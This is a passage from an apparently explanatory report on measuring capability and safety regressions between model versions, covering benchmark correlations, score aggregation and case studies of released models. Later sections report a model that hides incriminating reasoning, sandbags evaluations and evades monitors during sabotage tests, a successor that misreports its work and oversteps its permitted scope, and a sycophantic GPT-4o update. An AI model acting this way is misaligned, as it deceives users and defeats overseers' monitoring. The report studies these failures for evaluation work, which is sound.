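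where s is the score. The partial correlation of two tests is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if the checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one test also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other.

The ordinary and partial correlations between two tests can have opposite signs. Suppose in-distribution accuracy at four checkpoints is 60, 70, 80 and 90%, while accuracy is 52, 58, 68 and 82% on test A and 48, 62, 72 and 78% on test B. The ordinary correlation between A and B is 0.94. For both tests, the best straight-line fit to in-distribution accuracy predicts 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The residuals are +2, −2, −2 and +2 points for A and −2, +2, +2 and −2 for B, so the partial correlation, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is −1.

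In the experiments, the partial correlations followed no general pattern. The same two tests could have a strongly positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The tests didn't agree more in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made little difference.

Noise may account for some of the changes in sign. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B scored between 49.7% and 53.0% on three of the seven out-of-distribution tests, and at such low accuracy the residuals may be little more than random variation. The study also covers only one kind of task. The gaps in the table are better evidence, because they are much larger than the spread across runs. A developer who claims that a model generalises should therefore use several out-of-distribution tests and report the result of each.

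### Stability and correctness

Evaluators can also test generalisation by rewording a request and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called SAGO (Stability-Aware Generalization Objective). It varies a prompt's politeness, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, length and grammatical form, and compares the model's behaviour on each variant with its behaviour on the original.

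| Axis | What SAGO compares |
|---|---|
| Activation geometry | The network's internal states for the two prompts |
| Generation consistency | The two answers, in wording (the BLEU score) and in meaning (BERTScore) |
| Confidence and uncertainty | The probability the model gives to its answer, and the entropy, or spread, of its predictions |
| Response mirroring | Whether the answer copies a surface feature of the prompt, such as its politeness, noise or length |

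For each measure, they divide the change on variant v by a fixed scale factor to get Δ_v, and combine the changes over all n variants into a root mean square,

instability = √((1/n) Σ Δ_v²).

Squaring gives more weight to large changes and stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If a model's answers to three variants change by 0, −0.2 and −0.6, its instability is 0.37. A score of zero means the behaviour never changed.

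Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on 16 prompts from each of six datasets of open-ended questions, and report that rankings can reverse between datasets. GPT-5.4's wording was less stable than Gemini-2.5-Flash's on TruthfulQA (0.384 compared with 0.283) but slightly more stable on Natural Questions (0.354 compared with 0.373). But with only 16 prompts, the standard error of Gemini's score is about 0.08, so the difference on Natural Questions could easily be noise.

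Two measures of the same axis can also rank models differently, and the evidence for this reversal is stronger. Over all 96 prompts, Gemini's answers were more stable in wording (0.312 compared with 0.414), while GPT-5.4's were more stable in meaning (0.056 compared with 0.105). Both differences are more than three standard errors.

Omar and colleagues chose 16 prompts because, on TruthfulQA, their estimate of the spread between prompts changed little in larger samples. This justifies using 16 prompts to estimate the spread, but it doesn't make the averages precise enough to rank models. Using 128 prompts would reduce the standard error of the averages by almost two thirds.

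A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question would get a perfect score for generation consistency, and none of the four axes compares an answer with the truth. This is a counterexample to the paper's title, which claims that generalisation is stability and not accuracy. SAGO can also penalise a good model for giving a correct answer in different words, or for responding differently to the variants that insult it. In their conclusion, Omar and colleagues call high benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient, which is easier to defend than the title.

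Stability is still useful alongside accuracy. An evaluator could count a question as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. If a model gets 80% of the original questions right but only 50% under this stricter rule, then for 30% of the questions it answers the original correctly but fails at least one rewording. To detect a generalisation collapse, the evaluator would need both figures before and after the change.

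### Safety scores that follow capability

Tests with different names can measure nearly the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety tests mostly measure general capability. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variance in the benchmarks. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety test. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

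| Safety test | Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Three jailbreak attacks | Resisting the attack | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
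| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. If a new model scores higher on ETHICS than its predecessor, it is probably because the new model is more capable in general. "Safetywashing" means presenting this kind of improvement as progress on safety. A strong negative correlation makes a test equally predictable, but it means that a developer who raises general capability should expect the model to have more dangerous knowledge.

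Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend that developers not use tests whose scores correlate with capability as evidence of safety progress. Such tests can still be useful in a before-and-after comparison, because the correlations come from models that differ greatly in size and training, and fine-tuning can separate abilities that usually go together. For example, when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models made more errors on questions that invite misconceptions, although their MMLU scores mostly held steady. Because scores on such a test normally follow capability, a departure from that pattern can reveal a collapse.

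The choice of metric can also determine whether an axis adds information. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Across the chat models, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which measures departures from this, had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. The Brier score, which many researchers also use for calibration, had a correlation of 96%. It averages the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. For whether an answer is correct, it equals

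average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

where c is the model's confidence and a is its accuracy on answers with that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration, and the second is small when the model is very accurate. Suppose one model is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model wins, although only the second is calibrated. A developer who wants calibration as a separate axis should therefore report the RMS calibration error.

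### Benchmarks that no longer test generalisation

Many benchmarks come with training questions as well as test questions, and developers often train on the first and report accuracy on the second. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, investigated how much this accuracy shows about generalisation. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another copy, the oracle, on the test questions themselves. The Oracle Performance Gap is

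OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle,

where each P is that copy's accuracy on the test questions. A gap near zero means that training on the test questions gave no advantage.

The gap after reinforcement learning ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% for two Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% after learning from the training questions and 91.9% after learning from the test questions. After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions, the gap ranged from 4.7% to 36%.

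Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish generalisation from fitting the benchmark. But the gap also depends on the training method, since it was large on the same benchmarks under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers mainly strengthens answers the model can already produce, so the model may memorise little even when trained on the test questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model's oracle gained only 2.4 points over the baseline.

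The supervised results are also hard to interpret. The smaller model's oracle scored 40.0% on MATH, down from 62.2% before training, so fine-tuning made it worse even on questions it had trained on. On HeadQA, a medical benchmark, the supervised oracles' scores match the baseline scores to two decimal places for both models, which may be a copying error.

Whatever explains the small gaps, a benchmark's test questions are usually in-distribution for a model that has trained on its training questions. The score therefore belongs to the target axis, and the developer needs other data to show that the improvement extends further.

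Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on 2,000 similar problems from a pool of about 45,000, then tested on five groups of problems at increasing distance in meaning from the training set. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
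| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

In both models the benefit shrank steadily with distance and became a loss in the farthest group. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, and the steady decline is more convincing than the losses.

Difficulty can matter as much as subject. Chen and colleagues trained five models on MATH problems at five levels of difficulty and tested each model on all five levels. The models' average scores were nearly identical, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones. Reporting scores for each level would show this difference.

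### Choosing the axes

These results suggest starting with the target axis, then adding axes that are less and less related to it, along with several that depend on how the model answers. The table gives a basic set.

| Axis | What to measure | A loss it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The intended skill, on familiar data and on several datasets with different shifts | An improvement that disappears on unfamiliar problems |
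| Nearby skills | Related tasks, some with fixed options and some with open answers | Worse writing behind good classification |
| Distant skills | Abilities the training data don't cover | Worse instruction following after training on mathematics |
| Safety | Harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, truthfulness and ordinary open questions | Emergent misalignment in a model that still refuses harmful requests |
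| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence that no longer matches accuracy |
| Diversity | Differences among several answers to the same prompt | Uniform answers behind stable accuracy |
| Format compliance | Whether answers have the requested form, scored separately from their content | Single letters in reply to open questions |

*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) supports testing two kinds of nearby skill, classification and writing answers. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 did about as well as the original at classifying sentiment in unfamiliar datasets. But on several unfamiliar datasets that required written answers, more training examples brought no improvement. This may be because classification tasks share a small set of allowed answers, while the text a model has to write varies greatly between datasets.

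Accuracy can also remain steady while the range of answers narrows. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Such a drop matters to someone who asks for ten story ideas, though it may not affect someone who wants the one correct answer to an equation.

For format compliance, an evaluator can score the same answers once strictly and once tolerantly, as Yuan did, and report the difference. Users whose software needs an exact format can then see that the model has become less useful to them, without the report implying that it has lost the underlying ability.

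Before training starts, the developer should write down the axes, the tests for each and the threshold for failure. Otherwise the developer can easily dismiss a disappointing result by deciding afterwards that the axis was unimportant.

Developers should set some axes aside and not use them to choose data, settings or checkpoints. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a test makes the checkpoint look better than it is, as with the safe checkpoints of Schreiber and Goldstein. If 20 checkpoints are equally safe and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be almost 4 points too high on average.

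The reserved axes should include different kinds of test, not only new questions for existing tests. If a developer adds refusals to the training data until a refusal test recovers, new questions of the same kind will probably show a recovery too, but a test of how the model answers ordinary open questions may not. If the developer changes the training because of a reserved test, that test has become part of development, and the next version of the model needs a new reserved test.

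To find redundant axes, developers should compare changes in scores rather than the scores themselves. They could fine-tune the same model in many ways, including some they expect to damage it, and record how much its score on each axis changes. If changes on the other axes reliably predict the changes on one axis, they can test that axis less often. It is still worth testing occasionally, because a new training method might break the relationship.

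### Combining the scores

Developers often need to choose between models that differ on several axes, and the choice can depend on how they summarise the scores. In this invented example, a developer has trained three candidates from the same baseline to be better at mathematics. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Mathematics (target) | Coding | Safety | Instructions | Mean | Lowest score | Worst change | Backward transfer |
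|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 67.5 | 50 | – | – |
| A | 80 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 72.0 | 66 | −20 | −4.0 |
| B | 62 | 61 | 90 | 71 | 71.0 | 61 | 0 | +0.7 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 88 | 70 | 69.5 | 60 | −2 | −0.7 |

Model A has the highest mean, even though its safety score fell by 20 points. An equal-weight mean gives a point of mathematics the same value as a point of safety, which few developers would defend. The result is also sensitive to the weights. If safety counts for 30% instead of 25%, and the other axes share the rest equally, Model B has a higher mean than Model A.

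Comparing lowest scores still wrongly ranks A first, because its lowest score is 66, in coding, so its safety score of 70 doesn't affect the ranking. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, and 70 may be excellent for coding but unacceptable for safety. The worst change from the baseline is a better measure of collapse, and it correctly identifies A as the model that collapsed. But it also treats equal falls on different tests as equally serious, and with many axes the largest fall may be noise.

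One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. B dominates both the baseline and C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better at mathematics and B is safer. Dominance has the advantage of not requiring weights for the axes, but it often can't rank two models when there are many axes. If each of seven axes is equally likely to favour either model, independently of the others, one model dominates the other in only one of every 64 comparisons on average.

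Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), for models that learn a series of T tasks. If R(i, j) is accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i, then

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)],

where the sum runs over all tasks before the last. It is the average change on each earlier task since the model learned it, and a negative value indicates forgetting. The last column of the table adapts this idea by averaging the change from the baseline on the three off-target axes. Leaving out the target stops a large gain in mathematics from hiding the losses. But gains on one off-target axis can still hide losses on another. If A had gained 26 points in coding instead of 6, its backward transfer would be +2.7, with the same 20-point loss in safety.

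A more reliable approach is to set a maximum acceptable loss for each important axis, reject any candidate that exceeds a limit, and choose the remaining candidate that scores best on the target. With a limit of 3 points on every off-target axis, the developer would reject A and choose B. The limits also solve part of the problem with Pareto dominance, because a trivial loss on one axis no longer prevents a choice. The developer should report the full set of scores alongside any summary, so that readers with different priorities can make their own choice.

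### How many axes to test

Each additional axis takes more money and time. Testing 12 axes with 1,000 questions each at 20 checkpoints requires 240,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer, which is plausible for a model that writes out long reasoning, that is 2.4 billion tokens, not counting those used by any judge that scores the answers.

If the total number of questions is fixed, adding axes also leaves fewer questions for each. A developer with 12,000 questions could give 1,000 to each of 12 axes, with a standard error of about 1.4 points at 70% accuracy. Dividing the same questions among 60 axes would raise the standard error to about 3.2 points, and the extra comparisons would produce more false alarms.

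Omitting an axis also carries a risk. Let p be the probability that a serious loss occurs on an axis and no other test reveals it, and let L be the harm, in dollars, from missing that loss. Testing the axis is worthwhile if pL is greater than the cost of the test. If a test costs $2,000 and a missed loss would cost $1 million, the test is worthwhile when p is above 0.2%. Developers rarely know p precisely, but a largely redundant safety test may be worth keeping when a redundant test of general knowledge isn't, because a close substitute reduces p without making it zero and the harm from missing a safety loss can be very large.

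Developers can reduce the amount of testing by covering a few important axes thoroughly and many others briefly. For example, testing 50 skills with 20 questions each takes only 1,000 answers. The standard error for each skill is about 10 points, so this test would miss a loss of 5 points but would usually show a fall from 70% to 20%. The developer could then confirm the fall with a larger test. Developers could run the brief tests at many checkpoints and the thorough ones only on release candidates. A published evaluation should also list the important axes that the developer did not test. Otherwise, readers may assume those axes were stable.

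## What has been observed in released models

People outside a company can send an old model and its successor the same questions, but they can't see what the developer changed between the two or train a control model. Their comparisons therefore provide weaker evidence about causes than fine-tuning experiments do, but they cover the models people use.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions of commercial GPT models task by task, and gave early evidence that the models could respond differently after an update. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed rather than its ability. A test score can fall even when only behaviour has changed. As an extreme example, suppose the right answer to every question in a test is "yes", and a model that can't solve any of them switches from always answering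 "yes" to always answering "no". Its accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, although its ability is the same. If half of the right answers had been "no", the model would have scored 50% both times.

### Gains and losses inside one score

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, question by question. They asked each model the same 900 public questions 50 times each, which gave 135,000 responses in total. The set included 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. Requests to the three models differed only in the model's name, as when a customer upgrades the model behind existing software.

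A question counted as reliably better or worse if the model's success rate on it rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The table shows all nine comparisons.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean accuracy (points) | Reliably better (% of questions) | Reliably worse (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
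| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |

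Every row shows both reliable gains and reliable losses. On Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but was reliably worse on 6 of the 100 problems. Sol's score on the same benchmark then fell by 4.1 points, though 9 problems improved. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 7.3 points alongside losses on up to 8.3% of questions, but the 8.3% comes from a different benchmark, IFBench, where the mean rose by only 1.9 points.

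Most of these losses are within a single axis, as were the offsetting gains and losses that Harmon and colleagues counted after training. The step from GPT-5.5 to Sol comes closest to a generalisation collapse, because knowledge improved while mathematics and instruction following got worse. However, most developers would probably not count a 4-point fall on olympiad problems as failure.

The number of changes also depends on which model is the baseline. Results on 23 of the 100 mathematics problems changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 24 changed reliably between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Only 15 differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so the second upgrade must have reversed some of the first one's changes. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer changes than one who installed every release.

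Xu and Wu also drew one response per question and model at random, to imitate an evaluator who runs each benchmark once. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable losses, so a single run would have missed more than half of the reliable losses, and about half of the losses it showed would not have been reliable.

The three models ran at the same "medium" reasoning setting but did different amounts of reasoning. On Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.4 produced about 7,650 tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 about 3,710 and Sol about 3,770. Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain the loss in mathematics, since GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 with about half as many tokens, and Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 with slightly more.

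The shares of changed questions, from 12% to 24%, come from benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because a question that every model always gets right can't be used to detect a change. The widely used benchmarks GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro had too few questions with mixed results. A customer whose tasks are easy for all three models would probably see far fewer changes.

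### Losses in particular skills

A developer who knows which questions a model got worse on still needs to work out what those questions have in common. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sorting a benchmark's questions by skill. A language model reads the questions, without seeing any model's answers, and proposes several ways to divide them. The algorithm keeps the division in which each tested model performs more consistently within a group and the models differ more from one another. It then divides each group again in the same way, producing a tree of increasingly specific skills.

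They used such a tree to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. The two models' overall accuracy differed by only 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse at computing with large numbers and 11.8 points worse at adding up one sports team's results. It was also worse at basic arithmetic and at counting touchdowns, but 12.5 points better at finding locations in a text.

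These groups may be very small. A difference of 41.2 points would match the newer model getting 7 fewer questions right out of 17, and 11.8 points would match a difference of 2 out of 17. If each group has 17 questions and accuracy is near 80%, the standard error of a difference is about 14 points, so the sports result and the gain on locations could both be noise. The fall on large numbers is about three standard errors, so it is harder to dismiss, even though it is the largest difference in a whole tree of comparisons. Someone would still need to read the answers, because people write large numbers in several ways, such as with or without commas, and a strict scorer might not treat these alike.

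### When the scoring or the prompt decides the result

Surface format can affect how large a drop IFBench measures between models. Its official checker scores every answer twice. The strict score uses the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while the loose score first removes some differences in surface format. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but the loose score fell by only 0.04 points.

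The difference came from format failures. Out of 15,000 responses, the number that failed only because of format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed for other reasons hardly changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. The direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol shows a loss of 2.0 points under strict scoring but a gain of about 0.7 under loose scoring.

Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one, because a program can't use an answer whose format it can't read. The loose score is also a mean, so its stability doesn't rule out losses on individual questions. Format errors can't explain the fall in mathematics, because on Omni-MATH hard they fell from 26 in 5,000 responses to none.

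The choice of prompt can also reverse a result. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades with human grades for how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives a grade directly. With the EXAM prompt, it rates how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and the grade is derived from those ratings. On queries from 2019, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM.

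The loss under UMBRELA may come mostly from GPT-5 mini setting different thresholds between grades. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so it still ranked the passages nearly as well.

GPT-5 mini also lost more individual judgements than the paper's wording suggests. Yu and colleagues write that it lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct judgements under UMBRELA. But GPT-4o mini was right about 58% of the time, and 28% of that is only 16 points, less than the net fall of about 21. The figure makes sense as a share of all the passages, which would mean that GPT-5 mini misjudged nearly half of the passages GPT-4o mini had judged correctly. Since developers often use one model to score another, upgrading the judge partway through a series of tests could create an apparent collapse or hide a real one.

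### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders rarely learn what a developer's pre-release tests found. One exception is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

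The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests. Before a launch, the company ran evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. The results for this update generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions through users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

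Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

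The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied partly on such ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on approval makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores higher on a test of approval. The A/B test measured something close to what the update was trained to improve, so it couldn't serve as an independent check for side effects.

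OpenAI tentatively attributes the problem to a combination of changes in the update, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible, since several changes could each make a model slightly more agreeable without anyone noticing, yet together make it far too agreeable. But neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, or a figure for how much sycophancy increased.

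Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said that problems with behaviour, including deception, hallucination, reliability and personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

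### Advice that nobody asked for

A test for sycophancy may miss other problems in conversation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 49 models from eight families respond to people who want emotional support. Another language model played the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. One of these is advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when someone wants to be heard.

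From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the mean of the nine dimensions fell by 0.32. This was the largest fall in restraint among 26 transitions between adjacent generations, and the next largest was 0.47.

The mean fell so little mainly because it covers nine dimensions and most of the loss was on one of them, restraint. Two dimensions improved, recalling what the user had said earlier by 0.56 points and validating the user's feelings specifically by 0.23. But the mean fell by 0.32, or about 2.9 points in total, which implies a net loss of about 0.4 points across the eight dimensions other than restraint. The paper is also inconsistent about the mean. Its scoreboard of leading models seems to show GPT-5 scoring slightly higher overall than GPT-4.1, at about 8.3 compared with 8.0.

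GPT-5 could still listen when instructed to. Huang and colleagues reran the same scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice. GPT-5's restraint rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's level without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5's ability was hidden rather than lost, like the safety behaviour that Zheng and colleagues restored with ten examples. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points without the added instruction, which left it 0.65 below GPT-4.1.

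The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The instruction also raised the scores given by two other judges, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 points. The main judge scored GPT-5's ordinary answers unusually low, so its scores may also exaggerate the fall from GPT-4.1. GPT-5 offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1 in a count that didn't depend on these scores, which supports the claim that its behaviour changed. The comparison between the two models used only 26 scenarios, and some users would prefer the advice.

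Huang and colleagues hypothesise that training for helpfulness went too far, so that the model tried to solve problems when it should have listened. The instruction experiment shows that a prompt can restore the behaviour, but it can't show which part of GPT-5's training suppressed it.

### More capable and harder to monitor

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers use monitoring programs to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was better in most other respects.

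Astra was OpenAI's most capable broadly released model, and the first to reach the level of cybersecurity ability the company classes as critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The safety overview also describes it as more resistant to jailbreaks and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It answered unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, so the improvement in safety didn't come simply from refusing more readily.

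Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The overview gives no figures for the decrease in monitorability, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller system card as calling the decrease "substantial" and reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

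These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to do so, not how often it does so in ordinary use. In ordinary use, a model that misbehaves less has less misbehaviour to reveal, so a lower rate of incriminating passages is a sign of worse monitoring only when comparing cases in which both models misbehaved.

This loss matters more than a loss on most other axes because it makes other measurements less reliable. If a model can underperform without being detected, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence that it lacks them. If it can hide sabotage, few flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that Astra gamed its alignment tests, but a future evaluator would find it harder to rule this out. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on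 the chain of thought.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Later the same month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help, because of its own test results. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform without checking first.

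NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy", for example less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it didn't meet the company's standard for staying within scope or for telling users clearly what work it had done.

Both changes could have the same source. A model that keeps trying when a task gets difficult may also keep trying when the obstacle is a missing permission. Ren and colleagues similarly suspected that training on long reasoning taught their models to look for ways around their own refusals. The news reports contain no evidence for or against this explanation. If it were true, training a model to be less lazy would tend to make it work around missing permissions, unless the developer also trained it to distinguish between a difficult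 step and a forbidden one.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's measurements supported the launch, and the company went ahead despite a few testers' doubts. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it had tests for the behaviour in question and stopped the release because of the results.

### Causes and disclosure

None of these comparisons identifies the cause of a loss. Repeating the questions can show that the loss is real, and adding an instruction can show that the model still has the ability. But only the developer of a closed model can retrain it without one of the changes to find out which one caused the loss.

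Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several of the safety experts who were alarmed by this design did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability, though it would be an obvious explanation. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

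Developers also decide which results to publish. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, but according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal's report didn't identify the evaluations. Without their names and scores, nobody outside the company can check how much worse the model did or look for the same decline in the next release.

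Selective reporting can mislead even if every published number is correct. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on average, but its scores on 20 tests change independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the ten best results, those results will show an average gain of about 2.3 points, and most or all of the losses will be missing.

Cancelled models create a similar gap. Outsiders' comparisons of successive releases won't include GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public knows of its problems only because OpenAI confirmed them. Such comparisons probably underestimate how often training produces a collapse, because developers cancel some of the worst cases before release.

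Independent researchers can bias the picture in the opposite direction, because a large loss is more newsworthy than a stable score. The 41.2-point fall on DROP is the largest difference in a tree of skills, and the fall in advice restraint is the worst of 26 transitions. Xu and Wu reduced this problem by fixing their list of questions before collecting the main data, reporting all nine comparisons and releasing every response so that others can rescore them by different rules.

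## How to tell a real loss from noise or a scoring artefact

An evaluator needs the individual answers as well as the summary scores to tell whether a fallen score reflects a real loss, noise or a scoring error. Both versions of the model should answer the same questions with the same prompts and settings, and the evaluator should mark every answer right or wrong by the same rules.

### Counting flips

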